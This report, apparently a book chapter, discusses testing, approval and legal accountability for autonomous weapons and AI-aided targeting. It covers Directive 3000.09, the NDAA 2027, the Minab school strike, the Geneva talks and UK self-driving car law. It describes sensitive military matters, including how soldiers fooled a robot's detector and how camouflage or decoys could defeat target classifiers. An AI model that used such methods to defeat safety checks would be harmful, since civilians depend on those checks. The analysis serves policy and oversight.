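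People need time and independent information to veto a machine's decision. At 40 mph a car travels about 18 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 27 metres before she touches the brake. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had a minute, but little information that could have shown them the computer was wrong. When there is no time, it can be better to decide in advance what to do. Airline pilots normally follow their collision-avoidance system in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place the pilot's responsibility earlier, in checking before the flight that the system will let her do her duty.

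*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who only watch a machine lose practice in the skills they would need in a rare emergency, and recommends measuring how well they oversee it. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they check. A company could plant, say, 20 bad requests among those an agent submits for approval in a month. If the reviewer caught only five, her approval would be weak evidence that a request was sound.

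## How are autonomous weapons tested and approved?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its operator may have only seconds to stop a mistake, or may have no radio link to the weapon, so armies have to do most of the checking before they use it, through tests, legal reviews and approval by senior officials.

### Why weapons are harder to assure than cars

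Autonomous weapons have to work against enemies who try to fool them, a problem self-driving cars generally do not face. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight American marines tried to reach a robot without being detected. Its detection system had learned from marines walking around, and all eight got past it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

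Test statistics are reliable only if use resembles testing, and an enemy who adapts to the weapon undermines that condition. Suppose a weapon fails to recognise a tank in one test scene out of 1,000 because a tarpaulin covers the turret. Once the enemy finds out, it will cover every tank's turret, and the failure rate will be far higher than in testing. An enemy could also put decoys next to a clinic to draw an attack.

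Realistic test data for autonomous weapons are scarce. Waymo collects data every day its cars are on the road, but a missile may be test-fired only a few dozen times. By the 3/n rule, thirty firings without a misidentification would show only that the misidentification rate is below about 10%. Engineers can fly the missile's sensor on an aircraft without firing the missile, or simulate thousands of attacks, but they may have few pictures of the enemy's newest vehicles and cannot know how the enemy will disguise them.

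Defence ministries keep a weapon's failures secret because enemies could use that information to defeat it. This secrecy makes independent checks difficult, so people inside the ministry carry out most of the scrutiny.

There is also no accepted benchmark for "safe enough". Waymo can compare its cars with average human drivers, but nobody has a comparable record of how often soldiers attack the wrong target. Even with such a record, people would have to weigh missed threats against mistaken attacks. Looser criteria for classifying an object as a missile help a missile-defence battery hit more missiles but put friendly aircraft at greater risk, as in the Patriot shootdowns. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but they do not set an acceptable error rate.

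### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls the version of 25 January 2023 the first major update. The directive sets out which weapons need an extra review. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that it does not ban any type of weapon, though people inside and outside the Pentagon have often thought it does. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) notes that the policy has never required a human in the loop in all cases, contrary to another common belief.

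The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a "specific target group", and the weapon may then track and home in on it by itself. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and it counts as operator-supervised if a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review? |
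|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack | A gun that shoots down incoming rockets | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle | A gun that protects a drone boat from other drones | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that disables drones | No |
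| Other autonomous weapons | A munition that circles an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that fire at objects, not people. But a weapon can move from one category to another. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons meet several of the definitions, depending on their mode.

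The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes an imagined brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that an aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm seems to be semi-autonomous. But by the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, they may be choosing targets that nobody selected. The directive does not specify how narrowly a commander must define the group.

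Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 version of the directive in effect approved them, even those meant to kill people. Developers may therefore have an incentive to call a weapon semi-autonomous and leave its hardest decisions to the commander's definition of the target group.

### Two reviews and the evidence behind them

A weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice. Before formal development begins, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They can then examine only the design and the test plans. In the second review, before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials consider test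 results, training and whether operators can understand the controls. Military lawyers examine the weapon at both stages. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent.

Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Its designers must also make failures unlikely and limit their consequences. These requirements are sensible, but they aren't numerical, unlike those for Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector.

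The directive's best-known requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is even harder to test. Tan notes that the phrase has no formal definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 they had left it vague on purpose because the right level depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship from 20 missiles cannot approve every shot, while a commander hunting a single vehicle may have an hour to decide.

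But an inspector needs more specific promises for each weapon. The developer of the circling munition could promise, for example, that it will never attack outside a box 5 km across or more than 20 minutes after launch, and that a commander will know what civilian traffic to expect there. Testers can check the first two promises directly and the third through exercises with real commanders.

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the design limits and review requirements added in the 2023 version, but thought some changes to definitions made the policy worse. The organization prefers the standard of meaningful human control, which Tan considers equally ambiguous.

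On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again and required it to review the text every year. On 24 July, Tan described the work as still under way. As of early December, the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

### Britain's JSP 936 and the legal review

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapons, JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including software that recommends targets but leaves the attack to people. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI projects meet the rules. Projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people. Teams must keep assessing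 each system from concept to retirement.

A named officer makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk. But one officer may cover many projects and so know little about any particular weapon. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a separate American bill, would instead require accountable individuals for each system. British policy has the same problem of definition as American policy, since its standard is "context-appropriate human involvement".

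Both countries also review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol, and the United States, which has not, reviews weapons under its own policy. Neither country has to publish the results of its reviews.

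Legal reviewers of a rifle ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular target. They leave the legality of each shot to the soldier. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that judgement, so its reviewers also need to know how reliably it distinguishes a troop carrier from a bus in different weather. A lawyer cannot work this out from a description of the weapon, so the legal review depends on the test data and is limited by their weaknesses.

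### Retraining after approval

A review can establish that one version of a weapon was acceptable for particular targets and surroundings, on the evidence available at the time. That finding doesn't cover a retrained version, because retraining may change any of the neural network's parameters, including those that worked well.

Suppose a target recogniser has passed 3,000 test scenes without mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank, and engineers then retrain it to see through a new type of camouflage. They can run the same scenes again to check for new mistakes. But if they used those scenes to guide the retraining, a clean result may mean only that the network has adapted to the test. The scenes may also include no farm machinery under nets, which the new version might now mistake for a camouflaged tank. The engineers therefore need new scenes, especially ones that test what the retraining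 was meant to change.

Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when a weapon changes, including through machine learning. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what was approved. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly holds that a state must repeat the legal review after a significant modification. In both cases, somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review. An engineer may consider each weekly update routine, even if a year of them produces a very different weapon.

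One solution is to freeze the software between reviews, but an enemy who changes camouflage every month will soon make it outdated. Reviewers could instead approve a procedure for updates. They could fix the permitted targets and areas, require a minimum score on fresh test scenes, and demand a full review if any of these limits changed. Simple software outside the network could also enforce the limits on time and area, so that retraining the network couldn't change them. Approving a procedure is more practical for weapons that need frequent updates, but it doesn't show that a new version recognises civilians. The test scenes would have to be good enough to check that.

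### The Senate's rules and the final bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would in effect ban AI from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgement. It would also ban using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States.

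The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rest of the framework. Operators would need adequate data to monitor a weapon and the ability to supervise it, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon's existing review would become law, with criteria for testing, and a repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also ban autonomous decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but not the use of AI to choose their targets, which a separate bill would have prohibited. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

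Much of the framework draws on other bills. One, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the weapon's context, with the help of training and design, and to intervene in or end its use of force. This definition is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition and more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment".

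Some of these demands conflict with the reasons for using autonomy. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive explains that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons, because jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted one. The same jamming would stop an operator from supervising the weapon or calling it back. An onboard timer could still end the attack, but nobody could intervene if a school bus arrived. Records are also hard to preserve, because a munition's onboard data is lost when it explodes unless the data has already been transmitted. A neural network has no readable "logic" to record, but a stored image and the scores the network gave it would still be very useful.

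The repository may be the most valuable proposal, because reports of near misses from several units could reveal a fault that each unit had mistaken for bad luck. The repository would depend on soldiers reporting mistakes that might embarrass their commanders.

The House version called for guidelines on AI that supports planning, target development and recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such software can strongly influence an attack without counting as an autonomous weapon.

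The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and some testing provisions clearly survived. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the Pentagon's operational test office, an alternative testing route for selected programmes, test corridors for small drones, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats. It also creates a "test and evaluation repository". An earlier House Armed Services Committee draft described a repository of places where the military could test weapons, so this does not appear to be the Senate's incident repository.

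It is unconfirmed whether the negotiators kept the rules on human judgement, target records and nuclear launch. The bill's titles on procurement and on research and testing list no section on them, but the Senate's version did not put them in those titles either, so their absence there does not show that they were dropped. On 8 December the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

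### The test office and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate text would give much of the new work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is independent of the services that want the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number.

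The work would grow with the number of updates as well as the number of weapons. If the military had 20 types of autonomous weapon and updated each four times a year, the office would have to consider 80 new versions a year. It could delegate routine tests to the services, but would then have less independent evidence.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to field autonomous weapons faster. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would be the military's 12th combatant command. The Senate committee's June draft had proposed a similar robotics command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working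 by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The milestones Vincent reports cover staff, powers and guidance to the services, not testing.

### Speed and its critics

The Pentagon argues that delay is dangerous. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. In October a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A soldier could die because a defence against drones was still awaiting approval, and a test report would not include that death.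 Senators share part of this concern. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology.

Critics reply that the rules are already too weak to protect civilians. Wilbanks and Chappell argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that important gaps remain even in Congress's proposals. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum only nominally supports constitutional rights and civil liberties. The Center for American Progress calls for robust safeguards for safety, ethics and legal obligations in the defence bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

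The argument for approving weapons quickly is strongest for those that shoot down drones near a base, because delay leaves soldiers exposed and the target is usually a machine. Testers still need to check that these weapons will not fire at friendly aircraft. The argument is much weaker for a munition that searches a town for vehicles, because a mistake may kill civilians. Field experience can't fully replace testing for such a munition, because its users usually learn quickly whether it hit something but may never learn who was in the vehicle.

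The need for speed does not explain the cut to the test office either. The office's budget has recently been a few hundred million dollars a year, a tiny part of a defence request of about $1.07 trillion. If tests are delaying weapons, more testers and test ranges could shorten the wait. With fewer testers, the Pentagon will have to accept either longer delays or weaker evidence.

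## Who answers when an autonomous or AI-aided attack goes wrong?

Tests and reviews make a weapon less likely to attack the wrong target, but they cannot rule it out. After such an attack, there are four main legal routes, each requiring different proof. Prosecutors can charge someone with a war crime or charge that person's commander, and victims or their governments can claim against the state or sue the manufacturer.

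In an imaginary case, an officer launches a munition that searches an area 5 km across for troop carriers. An ambulance is driving through the area with dust over its red cross. The munition's software classifies the ambulance as a troop carrier, and the munition attacks it, killing three people.

### The officer and her commander

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at medical vehicles that display the protective emblem. Unless a provision sets a different standard, prosecutors must prove intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". The officer meant to destroy troop carriers and did not know that the ambulance was there, so she is not guilty of this crime. If she had set the munition to target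 ambulances, she would be as guilty as if she had shot at one herself.

The difficult cases involve recklessness, meaning that someone knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Suppose the officer had read a test report showing that the munition mistakes one ambulance in 50 for a troop carrier in heavy dust, and launched it during a dust storm. ICC judges have held that the Statute's default rule excludes recklessness, and knowing of a 2% risk is far from knowing that something will happen. But in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, though not negligently. The officer's guilt could therefore depend on which court tried her.

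Someone higher up the chain of command might know more. If an army's munitions encountered 200 ambulances in heavy dust, they would attack four on average, and the chance of at least one attack would be about 98%. A general who approved their use would be nearly certain that they would hit an ambulance, without knowing which one. That probably does not amount to intent, because any general who sends thousands of soldiers into a city can be nearly certain that one of them will shoot a civilian by mistake, and the law does not treat that general as having attacked civilians.

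Command responsibility does not solve this problem. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if she should have known about a crime, even if she did not, but only for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under her effective control. Prosecutors must therefore first show that one of those people committed a crime. Here the officer committed no crime, and a munition cannot commit one. If a human gunner had seen the red cross and fired anyway, his commander could have been guilty of failing to stop him. Replacing the gunner with a machine removes the person who might have committed the crime, and therefore the basis for charging the commander.

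National military law can go further, because many armies can punish negligence in carrying out duties. In practice they often don't bring criminal charges. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The attack involved no autonomous weapon, and the aircraft's crew thought they were firing at a building held by the Taliban. The American military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

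### The state and the manufacturer

A claim against the state does not require a guilty individual. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The first condition is easily met in the ambulance case, because the officer belongs to the armed forces and launched the munition on duty.

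It can be harder to show that a mistaken attack was unlawful, because some governments and lawyers hold that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has not broken the law. On that view, the claimant would have to rely on the duty to take precautions, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An army that never tested its classifier on dusty ambulances would probably have breached this duty, but one that tested it thoroughly and had a very unusual failure might not have, in which case it would owe the victims' families no compensation.

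Even a good claim can be hard to bring. The families usually depend on their own government to pursue it, the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states consent, and national courts generally refuse to judge a foreign army's conduct in war. In 1988, for example, the American cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

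Relatives also sued the American government and the companies that made Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the whole case in 1992, holding that the government had kept its immunity from lawsuits over combat and that the policy behind that immunity also barred the claims against the manufacturers.

A claimant who got past that bar would have to prove that the weapon was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. In the United States, the manufacturer has a further defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The manufacturer would lose this defence if it hid the test results on dusty ambulances, but would probably keep it if it disclosed them. Responsibility would then return to the army that bought the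 weapon despite those results. The ICC could not try the manufacturer in either case, because it can try only individuals.

The table shows how three versions of the ambulance case might turn out.

| Route | Freak error after thorough tests | Officer ignored a known weakness | Officer chose the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by the officer | No | Probably not at the ICC, possibly elsewhere | Yes |
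| Command responsibility | No | Only if the officer committed a crime | Yes, if her commander should have known and failed to act |
| State responsibility | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Claim against an American manufacturer | Very unlikely | Unlikely, even if it hid the weakness | No |

### Is there a gap in the law?

Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, that nobody could be held accountable for many unlawful deaths caused by fully autonomous weapons. Its reasons largely match the first column of the table: operators and programmers would lack intent, commanders would have no guilty subordinate to answer for, and immunity and the difficulty of proving a defect would defeat most civil claims. It concluded that states should ban such weapons.

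The law professor Rebecca Crootof sees a similar problem but proposes compensation. In a 2016 article, Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the laws of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should answer for these as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong that the wrongdoer must pay for, whether or not it is also a crime. In 2022, Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful attacks.

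This would amount to strict liability for states, so the families in the ambulance case would only have to show that the army's attack killed their relatives. An army that had to pay for every mistake would also have a financial reason to buy better classifiers. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and someone would have to persuade states to pay for attacks that are currently legal. The scheme would also leave Danaher's retribution gap open.

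In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an American defence department institute, Filler argues that any gap in responsibility comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. An army decides whether to field a weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict, and a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules that govern it.

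Filler also points out that human decisions under fire have always been opaque. A munition's log would not make anyone accountable, but it could give investigators better evidence than a frightened gunner's memory. Filler worries most that commanders will treat a confidence score as permission and feel that the machine has made the decision for them.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "responsible". Filler gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another because of negligence on the bridge. The navy removes her from command, since she answers for the ship whether or not she was present, but she does not go to prison for that alone. An army could apply the same rule to the general who approved the munition. This would close the gap in professional accountability, but it would not establish the intent prosecutors must prove for a war crime,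 or compensate the families.

The legal gap is therefore real, but machines are not its main cause. Kunduz shows that the law already leaves many deadly human mistakes without criminal punishment, a result states chose when they wrote the intent requirement. Autonomous weapons can widen the gap by removing the soldier who might have been found reckless. States could narrow it by making it a crime to deploy a weapon while ignoring evidence that it cannot recognise protected vehicles. The law could then punish people for what they did before the attack without treating them as if they had meant to hit an ambulance.

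### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike is the most important recent attack in which AI helped people choose targets. Nothing published so far suggests that an autonomous weapon chose the school, and Tomahawk cruise missiles fly to targets people give them.

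The deaths and the source of the missiles are reasonably well established. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*), while Iranian state media reported 168. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile struck the school, according to the agency's story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor the attack on a nearby Revolutionary Guard compound explained the damage.

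The people who chose the building may not have known it was a school. The mission found that American forces acted recklessly, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

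The explanation for the mistake rests on weaker evidence. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, so the headline overstates AI's role by mentioning no other cause.

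凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, says officials had classed the site of the Iranian primary school as military years before the attack. But commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets.

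Palantir's spokesperson answered that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Both statements could be true. The staff thought the software was doing the check and the supplier did not think that was the software's job, which is how a check can end up not being done. A safety case for Maven would have had to state who checks the age of target data, and a reviewer could then have asked for evidence that somebody did.

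Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time of the Minab strike. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final call, and cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough when software shortens the time available to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

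The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but had not released the findings by late November. In May, Central Command's commander, Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. Until the findings are released, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much Maven contributed, or whether the same outdated data would have led to the same attack without Maven.

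The four legal routes apply to Minab much as they do to the ambulance. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime. A prosecutor would need to show what a particular person knew, and the analysts who spotted the school in 2019 may have had no contact with whoever approved the target. The mission's finding of recklessness fits the Yugoslav tribunal's standard better than the ICC's. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

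The case against the state is much stronger. If the press reports are right, one part of the American government had information that another part needed, and checking it was feasible. The state cannot excuse itself by saying the information was in the wrong database. A claim against Palantir would face the same obstacles as the claim over Aegis, and the claimant would also have to show that the company had promised to flag old data.

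There is little evidence that Palantir's products protect civilians, although the company now emphasises civilian protection when promoting them (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

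### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so a resulting treaty would not cover a strike like the one in Minab, in which people launched missiles at a target that software had helped them choose.

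In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument. The Dutch chair developed them in a "rolling text", which the group revised at each session. Support for negotiating from that text grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026.

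Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a binding protocol. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

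The CCW works by consensus, however, and at its Seventh Review Conference in November the 128 parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the main positions:

| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions |
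| Russia | Held that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections |
| Group of seven states | Wanted a binding protocol |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules, and called for "meaningful human control" |
| Swiss presidency | Defended the result as a "significant step forward" that consensus allowed |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. It counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss are right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, which required only elements. But states can spend two years drafting detailed rules and still produce a document that isn't legally binding.

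The wording on human control is a compromise too. The May 2025 version of the rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on, for example, the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. "Control" is a stricter standard than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but the qualifier "context-appropriate" lets each army decide how much stricter.

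The talks' approach to accountability has rested on principles that the CCW's members adopted in 2019. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and armed forces must operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The munition therefore cannot be held responsible for the attack on the ambulance, but the principles create no new crime and no fund for the families.

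Binding limits on area and duration could still help the families. If the officer had sent the munition into a district where ambulances were driving all day, their government could argue that the officer's state had broken the limits, without having to show why the software failed. Whether their government can ever make that argument depends on what the experts recommend in 2028, and any state that opposed a treaty this year will be able to block one again.

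## Who is liable when a civilian system causes harm?

Someone hurt by a driverless car or a medical program can usually sue in an ordinary court, while the families of people killed in a mistaken military attack may find that no court will hear their case. The main questions in a civilian case are whom the injured person can sue and what she has to prove. Liability rules also affect assurance, because a company has more reason to test its system and keep the results if they would help it in court or if a regulator can punish it for hiding them.

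### Britain's authorised company

Britain plans to make one company answerable for how each self-driving car drives. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it. An "authorised self-driving entity", probably the manufacturer or the software's developer, then has general responsibility for keeping the car to that standard. On journeys with nobody ready to take the wheel, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems.

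A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself, and she commits no offence if it runs a red light. The protection does not cover her own condition, such as being drunk. She also loses it if the car asks her to take over and she has not done so by the end of a set period. (The Act would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, because a car that someone has to monitor does not count as travelling autonomously.)

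The transport secretary can act against the company without showing carelessness if the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, excluding offences that depend on the driver's state of mind. The company may have to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and it can lose its authorisation.

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers most compensation for accidents caused by self-driving cars. Suppose a self-driving car turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. The car's insurer must pay her if the car at least partly caused the accident, whether or not anyone was at fault, though it pays less if she was partly to blame. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to her, such as the manufacturer. The insurer still has to prove a defect or negligence, but it has more money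 and expertise than the cyclist and can look for patterns across many claims.

The 2024 Act gives companies a strong reason to be honest about the evidence they have. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding information that the rules require, is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a higher risk of the kind of incident that later kills or seriously injures someone. But a company that never tests its cars in heavy snow has no bad results to withhold, so the regulator's rules have to require the test.

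### Britain's progress so far

Hardly any of this applies yet. The transport secretary cannot authorise a car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, said the government would put the statement before Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the whole Act to be in force in the second half of that year. As of June 2026, the government had not listed any vehicle as self-driving under the 2018 Act, so no insurer had had to pay under it (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

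A permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened early, on 15 May 2026. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that no operator had completed its first stage in London by 4 September. Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides there on 3 September, with a licensed driver in every car who remains legally responsible for the car. This was still the case on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

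The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so the government also has to settle what "careful and competent" means. Its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes judging cars by their behaviour, such as how well they anticipate hazards and obey traffic rules. Cars that behave like careful and competent drivers may still be less safe collectively, although the government reasons that they will be as safe. An examiner can see whether a car gives cyclists enough room, but a driving test is far too short to reveal a rare fatal fault. The Act does require the government to monitor authorised cars and report on them every year, which could reveal such a fault after release.

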